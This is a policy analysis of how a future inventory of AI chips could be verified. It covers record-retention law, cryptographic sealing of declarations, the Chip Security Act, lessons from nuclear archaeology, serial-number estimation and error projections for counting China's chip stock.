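| Record | Who holds it | What inspectors couldn't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging logs | Chip manufacturers | Check whether a vendor left chips out of its sales |
| Serial-number lists | Vendors and server builders | Tell a declared chip from a substitute |
| Invoices | Sellers and buyers | Name the first owner and any later ones |
| Shipping papers | Exporters, carriers and customs services | Follow a chip to a country or an address |
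| Warranty files | Vendors and server builders | Notice that a chip has changed hands |
| Data-centre asset registers | Operators, and sometimes their lenders | Show where a chip was between its sale and the first inspection |
| Disposal certificates | Owners and recyclers | Tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one |

Governments should secure the logs and serial-number lists first, because a few large companies hold these records, which cover most of the world's chips. Thousands of owners hold the asset registers and disposal certificates, and an owner who wanted to hide chips could forge both. But disposal certificates matter more as chips age, because an owner can more easily claim that a missing chip failed. The recycler's own copy of a certificate would make a forgery easier to spot.

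### How long the law protects them

US export rules already require companies to keep many of these records for five years. The rules, in BIS's *Part 762*, cover contracts, correspondence, account books and financial records, among other things. The five years run from the latest of the export, any later move or diversion that the company knows about, and the end of the transaction.

The rules have gaps that matter for an inventory. They exempt warranty certificates and sales summaries, and they list serial numbers as a required record only for certain firearms. A chip exporter that has a list of serial numbers must keep it, but doesn't have to make one. A company that stores scanned documents must be able to find them by party, country or document number, but doesn't have to make them searchable by chip serial number.

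Other laws set their own retention periods. The US rules on export statistics, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, also apply to carriers. The last column of the table gives the earliest date a company could destroy its records for a chip shipped on 30 June 2023.

| Law | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Earliest destruction |
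|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Parties to the export | Five years from the latest of the three events | 30 June 2028 |
| US export statistics rules | Exporters, agents and carriers | Five years from export | 30 June 2028 |
| US customs rules | Importers | Five years from entry | 30 June 2028 |
| EU customs code | Importers and exporters | Three years from the end of the year | End of 2026 |
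| EU rules on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) | Exporters | Five years from the end of the year | End of 2028 |
| Taiwan's accounting law | Companies in Taiwan | Five years for invoices and ten for account books, after the year's accounts close | Early 2029 and early 2034 |

National tax laws may require European companies to keep invoices for longer. Taiwan's accounting law would require TSMC to keep its invoices, but probably not its production logs.

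US export rules require companies to keep records for five years, so during 2028 they could destroy their records for chips shipped in 2023. The five years have already passed for chips shipped before December 2021, including many A100s. Harack and colleagues think verification needs five years of preparation. If an agreement began after that, in December 2031, the rules would no longer require companies to keep records for most of the chips that exist today. Large vendors may well keep their records longer than the law requires, but small resellers have less reason to.

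The rules also let sellers destroy records sooner when they never learn that a buyer smuggled the goods. Suppose a seller ships a server to Malaysia in June 2023, and the buyer sends it on to China in March 2025. The seller must keep its records until March 2030 if it knows about the second shipment, but can destroy them in June 2028 if it never finds out.

BIS could prevent much of this loss by sending companies a letter requesting the records. Once BIS or any other government agency asks for particular records, even informally, companies may not destroy them without the agency's written permission, even if the records are more than five years old. BIS could ask vendors and server builders for their delivery lists of AI chips since 2020, and the companies would have to keep the lists until BIS gave permission to destroy them. The rule refers to "a certain record or records", so BIS would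 be safer naming the files it wants than asking for everything.

### Bankruptcies, mergers and resale

Legal retention periods do little to protect records once the company that held them has closed. Suppose a cloud company with 5,000 chips goes bankrupt in 2027 and the liquidator sells its servers in 12 lots. The vendor's files still name the bankrupt company as the owner. One buyer may have an invoice for "50 used servers" without serial numbers, and the company's asset register may be deleted when nobody pays for its online storage. A lender that accepted the chips as collateral might still have a list, as with the rack in Shanghai. Courts could prevent most of this loss by requiring liquidators to file the asset register before they sell anything.

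Mergers do less damage because the new owner usually takes over the files. But it may move them to another system and copy only open accounts, which would leave out records of old deliveries.

The only records of a private resale may be the seller's and buyer's invoices. If both are small companies that throw out old paperwork, the chip can be traced only as far as its previous owner. The monthly reports under BIS's November 2026 rule are safer from all these losses because BIS holds them itself.

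### Making companies keep more

The simplest change would be to require companies to keep records for longer. BIS explained in a 2026 notice that the five-year period matches the time limit for pursuing violations, so the agency has little reason of its own to ask for more. The record-keeping period for US sanctions was also tied to the time limit for violations, and when Congress extended that limit, the Treasury raised the period from five years to ten, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC to Extend Required Recordkeeping Timelines in March* (2024). A ten-year rule for AI chips would protect the 2023 records until 2033 if it took effect before companies started destroying them in 2028, but it wouldn't help where no records were made.

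A duty to report each transfer, as in Belfield's proposed registry, would create new records but be hard to enforce worldwide. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* notes that the United States already makes American organisations report transfers of defence goods, but has no precedent for demanding reports on sales between two foreign companies. To require such reports, it would have to expand its rules on foreign products made with American technology and threaten to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expects American allies to object to the surveillance. Smugglers wouldn't report their sales, so for a smuggled chip the registry would mostly show the last transfer before the smuggling began.

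Companies could also deposit copies of their records with a trusted holder, such as a notary or an international body. The copies would survive a bankruptcy, and the company couldn't secretly alter them. To protect its customers' names, a vendor could encrypt the records and divide the key among several holders, so that none could read them alone. The holders would have to last for decades and agree in advance on when to open the records.

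### Sealed declarations

An owner that trusts nobody with its files can still commit to their contents by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its code or find a second file with the same code.

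Arms-control researchers have proposed cryptographic escrow for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggested that it could encourage states to make baseline declarations of their warheads, which most are reluctant to do. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) worked out a version for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea feared that the list would guide an attack.

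For a chip owner with four sites, the method would work like this:

1. The owner writes an entry for each site, such as "Northmoor 1, 10,000 H100s, 31 December 2026", and adds a long secret random number. Without that number, a rival could try every plausible count of chips until one gave the published code.
2. It adds a second random number that an outside party has just chosen. This proves that the owner sealed the entry after that number existed.
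3. It hashes each of the four entries, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then joins and hashes the two results. It publishes only the final code. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
4. When an agreement comes, the owner reveals the Northmoor entry with its random numbers, the code for the neighbouring site and the combined code for the other two. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If it gives the published code, the owner hasn't changed the entry, and the details of the other three sites are still secret.
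5. Inspectors visit Northmoor and count the chips.

The proof stays short for long lists. An owner with 1,024 sites would need to reveal only ten codes along with the entry.

Step 5 is essential because the published code proves only that the owner hasn't altered its records, not that they were true. The country with 10,000 chips could seal a list of 7,000, and the code would still match.

Philippe and colleagues deal with omitted sites by dividing a map of the country into a grid. At the resolution they chose, North Korea has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 grid points. Each has its own entry in the tree, and most entries commit the country to having nothing there. If the United States suspected a building, it would name the grid point and North Korea would have to open that entry. Inspectors could visit a listed site later, but would make a special inspection if the entry listed nothing. North Korea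 couldn't add the site after the challenge, so leaving it out would have been risky from the start.

An owner could cheat by sealing two lists, one with 7,000 chips and one with 10,000, and later opening whichever suited it. Governments could prevent this by accepting only one signed code per owner for each date. Philippe and colleagues would also have each new declaration include the code of the previous one, so that if an owner rewrote an earlier year, its code would no longer match the one in the next declaration.

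The code doesn't preserve the records, either. If an owner deletes its files or claims to have lost them, no records are available to check against the code. Sealing therefore works best when combined with a deposit or a legal duty to keep the originals.

Old hash functions can also fail. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, a once widely used function. With a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so the seal holds as long as one of them does, and resealing the records if doubts arise.

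A country can seal its records without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could make a protected declaration of its missile silos on its own, using open-source tools and public random numbers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines sealed records with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If the method worked for chips, a country could prove that its sealed total was below a limit without opening the list, though the proof would be only as reliable as the list.

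Vendors' delivery lists are probably the best records to seal first for a chip inventory. An owner that seals a list of its own chips may already be planning to cheat, but a vendor in 2026 doesn't know which customers will hide chips in 2031. Once the vendor has sealed its list, no customer or government can pressure it into changing the entries unnoticed.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon create another source of records. Its *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report credible signs of diversion. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

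By November the Senate had added it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Those two acts would mainly restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In early December congressional leaders agreed to keep all three in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress hadn't published the final text and still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

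A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May and went to the House. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act, may be the best guide to the Act's final wording. It extends the duty to supply information for the Commerce Department's record from licence holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips. It also allows on-site inventories as a security mechanism, and each inventory would be a small count of chips.

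Three limits would reduce its value for a baseline. The bill would allow the department to keep the record but not require it to. The security requirement would start up to a year after the bill became law and would apply when someone exported or transferred a chip. An H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed there might therefore never be covered. The requirements also exclude chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

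### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. That objection has been weaker since 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia hasn't announced penalties for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

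The government's costs may be a bigger problem than the companies'. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes BIS as short of money and modern technology, and thinks private auditors could do some of the checking if BIS set up an accreditation system. Avellar also warns that estimating a chip's location from signal delays reveals little while the chip is in transit or storage, when invoices and shipping papers matter most.

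Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who broke into the tracking system might learn where sensitive chips are, or even disable them. The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says a software update could estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles without seeing what it computes. That estimate is rough enough to protect secret sites fairly well, but too rough for an inventory. Many of Johor's data centres are within 50 miles of Singapore, so the check might not show which country a chip was in.

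CAIS Action Fund responds to the surveillance objection by saying that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This leaves out the Commerce Department's power to keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. Using that power would give the inventory its best source on exported chips, but it would also make the privacy objection much stronger. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale computing from such rules, which would spare most universities and small firms. For large owners, the department could accept sealed records and ask to see only the entries for chips that turned up in the wrong place.

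## Reconstructing the stock years later

If nobody counts the chips now or keeps the records, inspectors will have to estimate the past stock from the remaining evidence. Nuclear researchers have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s, and some of their methods don't depend on a country's own records.

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed that inspectors first ask for the history of each plant that could have made weapons material, then check whether its operating logs, uranium purchases and electricity use were consistent. But people who know a plant well could invent a consistent false history. Inspectors can test old paper files by comparing the ink, paper and signatures with genuine documents from the same years, but people can alter computer files without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore looked for physical changes that production had made in the plants and their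 waste.

### A reactor's graphite

All of Russia's weapons plutonium, and much of America's, came from reactors built around a large block of graphite. The graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, while operators keep replacing the fuel. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, describe how inspectors could use it to estimate all the plutonium a reactor ever made:

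1. Uranium atoms in the fuel split and release neutrons, which the graphite slows down. Some of these neutrons turn other uranium atoms into plutonium.
2. A few neutrons hit impurities in the graphite, such as calcium and titanium, and turn one isotope into another. (Isotopes are forms of the same element with different masses.)
3. Inspectors take small samples from known places in the block, extract an impurity and measure the proportions of its isotopes.
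4. From the change in those proportions, they calculate how many neutrons passed through each place.
5. With a computer model of the reactor, they convert the neutrons into plutonium made nearby, then add up the whole core.

When only a small share of the atoms has changed, Fetter gives a simple formula for step 4:

share of atoms changed ≈ σ × Φ

σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For calcium-40, σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If Φ is 10²² after decades of operation, about 0.4% of the calcium-40 has become calcium-41, an isotope that hardly exists in nature. With half as many neutrons, the share would be 0.2%.

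Fetter expected an error of about 10%, and the main full-scale test did better. Between 1995 and 1997, American researchers took 90 samples from a reactor at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales that was closing down. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, they estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2%, without knowing the operator's own figure. The operator's records agreed to within 0.3%. If the standard error was right, a match that close had only about a 5% chance, so luck probably helped. The researchers also needed special statistics to correct for the graphite's low titanium content.

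*The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) puts the standard error of plutonium production estimates below 2% for graphite reactors whose design and operation are well understood. The total for several reactors can be more accurate because independent errors partly cancel. For Russia's 13 reactors, independent errors of 5% each would give 5% / √13 ≈ 1.4% for the total. Inspectors would also have to allow for the plutonium that plants lost while extracting it from the fuel, which adds 1% to 2%.

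The isotopes last so long that waiting doesn't spoil the evidence, but dismantling the reactor can make it much harder to use, because inspectors need to know where in the block each sample came from. Even sealing the core raises the cost of sampling, and in 2014 Wood and colleagues pointed out that one American reactor would be sealed within about a year.

### Evidence in waste

Enrichment plants, which make weapons uranium, have no graphite block. They split natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and leftover "tails" that contain less of it. The weight of the tails doesn't show what the plant made. Fetter calculates that 1,000 kg of tails could come from making either 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

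A third isotope, uranium-234, offers a clue to what a plant made, because making weapons-grade uranium removes more of it from the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. In tails with 0.2% uranium-235, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is about 278 if the plant made reactor fuel and about 312 if it made weapons-grade uranium. That 12% difference is easy to measure, but the uranium-234 content of natural uranium can vary by more than 10%, so inspectors would also need samples of the ore or the product.

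An owner could also hide the tails, but Fetter estimates that concealing 10% of American weapons uranium would have meant hiding 100,000 tons of them.

By 2014 nobody had a mature way of estimating past uranium enrichment from physical evidence. Wood and colleagues give an uncertainty of 120 tonnes for the roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that Russia made. Perfect measurements of uranium-235 in the tails would reduce that uncertainty by only 7 to 10 tonnes, because most of it is about how much enrichment work the plants did. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes using radiation damage in PTFE (Teflon). Its measurements could distinguish weapons-grade production from reactor fuel production at the doses expected after a plant made enough uranium for one weapon.

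Extracting plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste whose mix of isotopes depends on the reactor and on how long ago it ran. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) tested a statistical model on 600 simulated samples from three types of reactor. The model picked the wrong type once and gave no clear answer once. The test data came from the same simulations the model relied on, which makes this result less impressive. In a separate test with mixed waste, each sample combined only two batches of fuel, while real waste may combine many.

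### The American plutonium accounts

Even a country with full access to its own sites can fail to account for everything it made. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium* gave the first comprehensive figures for the government's stock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updated them:

| Tonnes of plutonium | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
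| Made or acquired since 1944 | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Removed (weapons tests, waste, decay and other uses) | −9.2 | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| What should be left | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| What was there | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The 1994 difference was 2.5% of all the plutonium acquired, which would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kg each. The department chose to publish the figures and had little to gain from inventing a gap, so this is good evidence that an honest owner can fail to account for all its material.

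Much of the missing plutonium probably never left government sites. The U.S. Department of Energy thinks a large part of what is still missing went into waste in amounts that staff understated. At Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, it attributes 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes still missing to waste sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s.

The production figure may also be wrong. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* argues from later waste figures that the government made 0.4 to 3 tons more plutonium than it had declared. Wood and colleagues report gaps in Britain's accounts of 0.29 tonnes for plutonium and 0.22 tonnes for highly enriched uranium, due partly to records that were missing or hard to interpret.

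An honest chip owner should leave less than 2.5% of its stock unexplained, because chips don't have to be weighed or recovered from pipes. But lost files and unrecorded disposal would affect a chip inventory in the same way. If they left 2.5% of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 unexplained, that would be 500,000 chips.

### What carries over to chips

Making AI chips leaves no useful trace in the factory, so inspectors would have to rely on other evidence. A lithography machine that has printed a million AI processors looks much like one that has printed phone processors. Its parts wear according to how many wafers it has processed, not which chips were on them, and technicians replace the worn parts.

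**Maintenance and materials records.** Factories need more spare parts, chemicals and blank wafers when they make more chips. Foreign suppliers hold some of the records of these purchases, so inspectors could use them even if the factory's country refused to help. But the records would indicate only the total number of wafers, so inspectors would still have to guess how many were for AI chips and how many processors on each wafer worked.

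Records of memory and packaging output correspond much more closely to AI chips, because most high-bandwidth memory goes into those chips. The records become less useful as Huawei turns to Chinese memory.

A chip recycler's disposal records are the nearest equivalent to enrichment tails, but the physical waste is tiny by comparison. If a server with eight H100s weighs 125 kg, the servers for 10,000 chips weigh about 156 tonnes. Once a recycler has shredded the chips, inspectors can't tell from the scrap how many there were.

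Interviews with staff are more useful for finding lost files or a forgotten warehouse than for producing a precise number. A former packaging manager might remember whether a plant shipped 50,000 or 500,000 chips a quarter, but probably not whether it shipped 50,000 or 55,000.

All of these depend on someone's files or memory. Fetter could turn to physical evidence when the paperwork looked suspicious, but someone reconstructing a stock of chips would have little physical evidence beyond the surviving chips.

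### Estimating production from serial numbers

If a company numbered its chips in order, the numbers on a few surviving chips can show roughly how many it made. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks.

Suppose a company numbered its chips from 1 to N, and inspectors find k of them at random. The k numbers divide the range into k + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The highest number found, m, is therefore about one gap below N. Each gap is roughly m/k, so:

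N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If inspectors find 20 chips and the highest number is 9,500:

9,500 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 9,974

The standard error is about 475 chips, or 5%. The company can't have made fewer than 9,500, and it probably didn't make more than 11,000. If it had made 11,000, the chance that all 20 chips were numbered 9,500 or lower would be (9,500/11,000)²⁰, or about 5%.

The method could be most useful for Huawei, whose sales files are in China. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. If Huawei numbered that year's chips in a single series, and 20 of them turned up in recycling yards, the highest numbered 760,000, the estimate would be about 798,000 and the 200,000 figure would be impossible.

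The formula can also go badly wrong. Here are three ways, for a company that really made 10,000 chips:

| Problem | What inspectors find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The series doesn't start at 1 | 20 numbers from 1,000,500 to 1,009,500 | 1,059,974 |
| All 20 chips come from one early delivery | A highest number of 2,500 | 2,624 |
| One chip has a forged number | A highest number of 50,000 | 52,499 |

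If inspectors don't know the starting number, they can use the spread of the numbers instead of the highest one. The spread in the table is 9,000, which gives an estimate of 9,000 × 21/19 − 1 ≈ 9,946. The other two problems are harder to fix, because inspectors may not know that their sample is biased or that a number is false. The method also fails if the serial number is a code for the factory, week and model, unless inspectors can work out which digits are the running count of chips.

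Even a correct estimate gives the number of chips made, not the number in a particular country. For that, inspectors could compare two independent lists. Suppose they record 1,000 serial numbers on visits to a country's data centres, a leaked set of asset registers contains 500, and 50 chips are on both lists. The visits covered a tenth of the leaked list, so they probably covered about a tenth of the whole stock:

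1,000 × 500 / 50 = 10,000 chips

But if both lists came mostly from the same large data centres, the overlap would be bigger and the estimate too low. With 250 chips on both lists, the estimate would be only 2,000.

### Evidence that improves with time

The case for counting now assumes that accuracy falls with every year of delay. Some evidence about hidden chips gets better instead.

Prosecutions are the clearest example of evidence that emerges later, since the Supermicro case led ChinaTalk to raise its smuggling estimate. Defendants who plead guilty may reveal more. But the time limit for pursuing export violations is five years, so new cases about chips smuggled in 2025 should become rare after 2030.

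Defectors can release a lot of evidence at once, as in Iraq in 1995, but nobody can plan an inventory around them. Declassification is more predictable but can be very slow. The United States declassified its plutonium holdings at eight sites in 1993 and the rest in 1996, about 50 years after production began.

Clearing out old sites can also improve the count. The American inventory difference fell by 0.4 tonnes between 1994 and 2009 because workers found plutonium while clearing out buildings at Rocky Flats and Hanford. A company that empties an old data centre might find servers that aren't listed in its register, but only if someone checks the machines against the register before the company sells them.

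Outside estimates can also become more precise long after production stops. China is thought to have stopped making weapons plutonium around 1990. Most earlier estimates of its output ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes, but Wood and colleagues cite a newer one of 2 tonnes, give or take 0.5. China hasn't published its own figure, so nobody can be sure the newer estimate is more accurate.

Records also don't disappear at a steady rate. The accuracy of a reconstruction could hold up for years and then drop sharply when a retention period ends or a reseller goes bankrupt.

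### An early count against a late one

A rough calculation for China shows how these effects might combine. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate put about 1.8 million H100e in the country. Half the width of its published range is 4.8% of that total for legal imports, 31.7% for smuggled chips and 14.9% for chips made by Chinese companies. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

√(4.8² + 31.7² + 14.9²) ≈ 35%

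The same rule works for a later count of whichever of these chips still exist, with one more source of error. Inspectors would have to allow for chips that owners had scrapped without proof. If between 2% and 10% of the chips disappear each year, 73% to 94% would be left after three years and 35% to 82% after ten. The table gives each error as a percentage of the remaining stock:

| Source of error | Now | In three years | In ten years | Where the figures come from |
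|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 5% | 5% | 10% | Published range; the rise is an assumption |
| Smuggled chips | 32% | 16% | 16% | Published range; the halving is an assumption |
| Chips made in China | 15% | 15% | 15% | Published range; no change is an assumption |
| Chips scrapped without proof | 0% | 13% | 40% | Calculated from the assumed 2% to 10% a year |
| Combined | 35% | 26% | 47% | Calculated |

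The error for legal imports rises by year ten, assuming some sales and customs files are lost. The smuggling error halves, assuming prosecutions and investigations keep producing evidence. The error for Chinese production stays the same because outsiders already lack Huawei's files.

Changing the assumptions changes which count is best:

| Assumptions | Now | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
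| Evidence on smuggling improves, as above | 35% | 26% | 47% |
| Evidence on smuggling doesn't improve | 35% | 38% | 54% |
| Evidence on smuggling improves, and owners prove each disposal | 35% | 22% | 24% |

Accuracy falls steadily only in the middle row. In the other two, the count made three years from now is the most accurate. With proof of each disposal, even a count made ten years from now is more accurate than one made today from public estimates.

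These percentages are rough. The smuggling range is lopsided, so the true total is more likely to be far above the estimate than far below it. The errors may also not be independent. In ten years people should know much better how fast chips fail, but that would help only partly, because owners also scrap working chips when newer ones become cheaper to run. If sales kept growing, the chips in the table would by then be a small part of China's stock.

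The 35% error for a count made now also assumes that outsiders do the counting from public sources. If inspectors took the vendors' serial-number lists to buyers and this halved the smuggling error, the combined error would fall to about 22% without waiting for prosecutors. It would stay there if each later disposal were proven and the sales files were kept.
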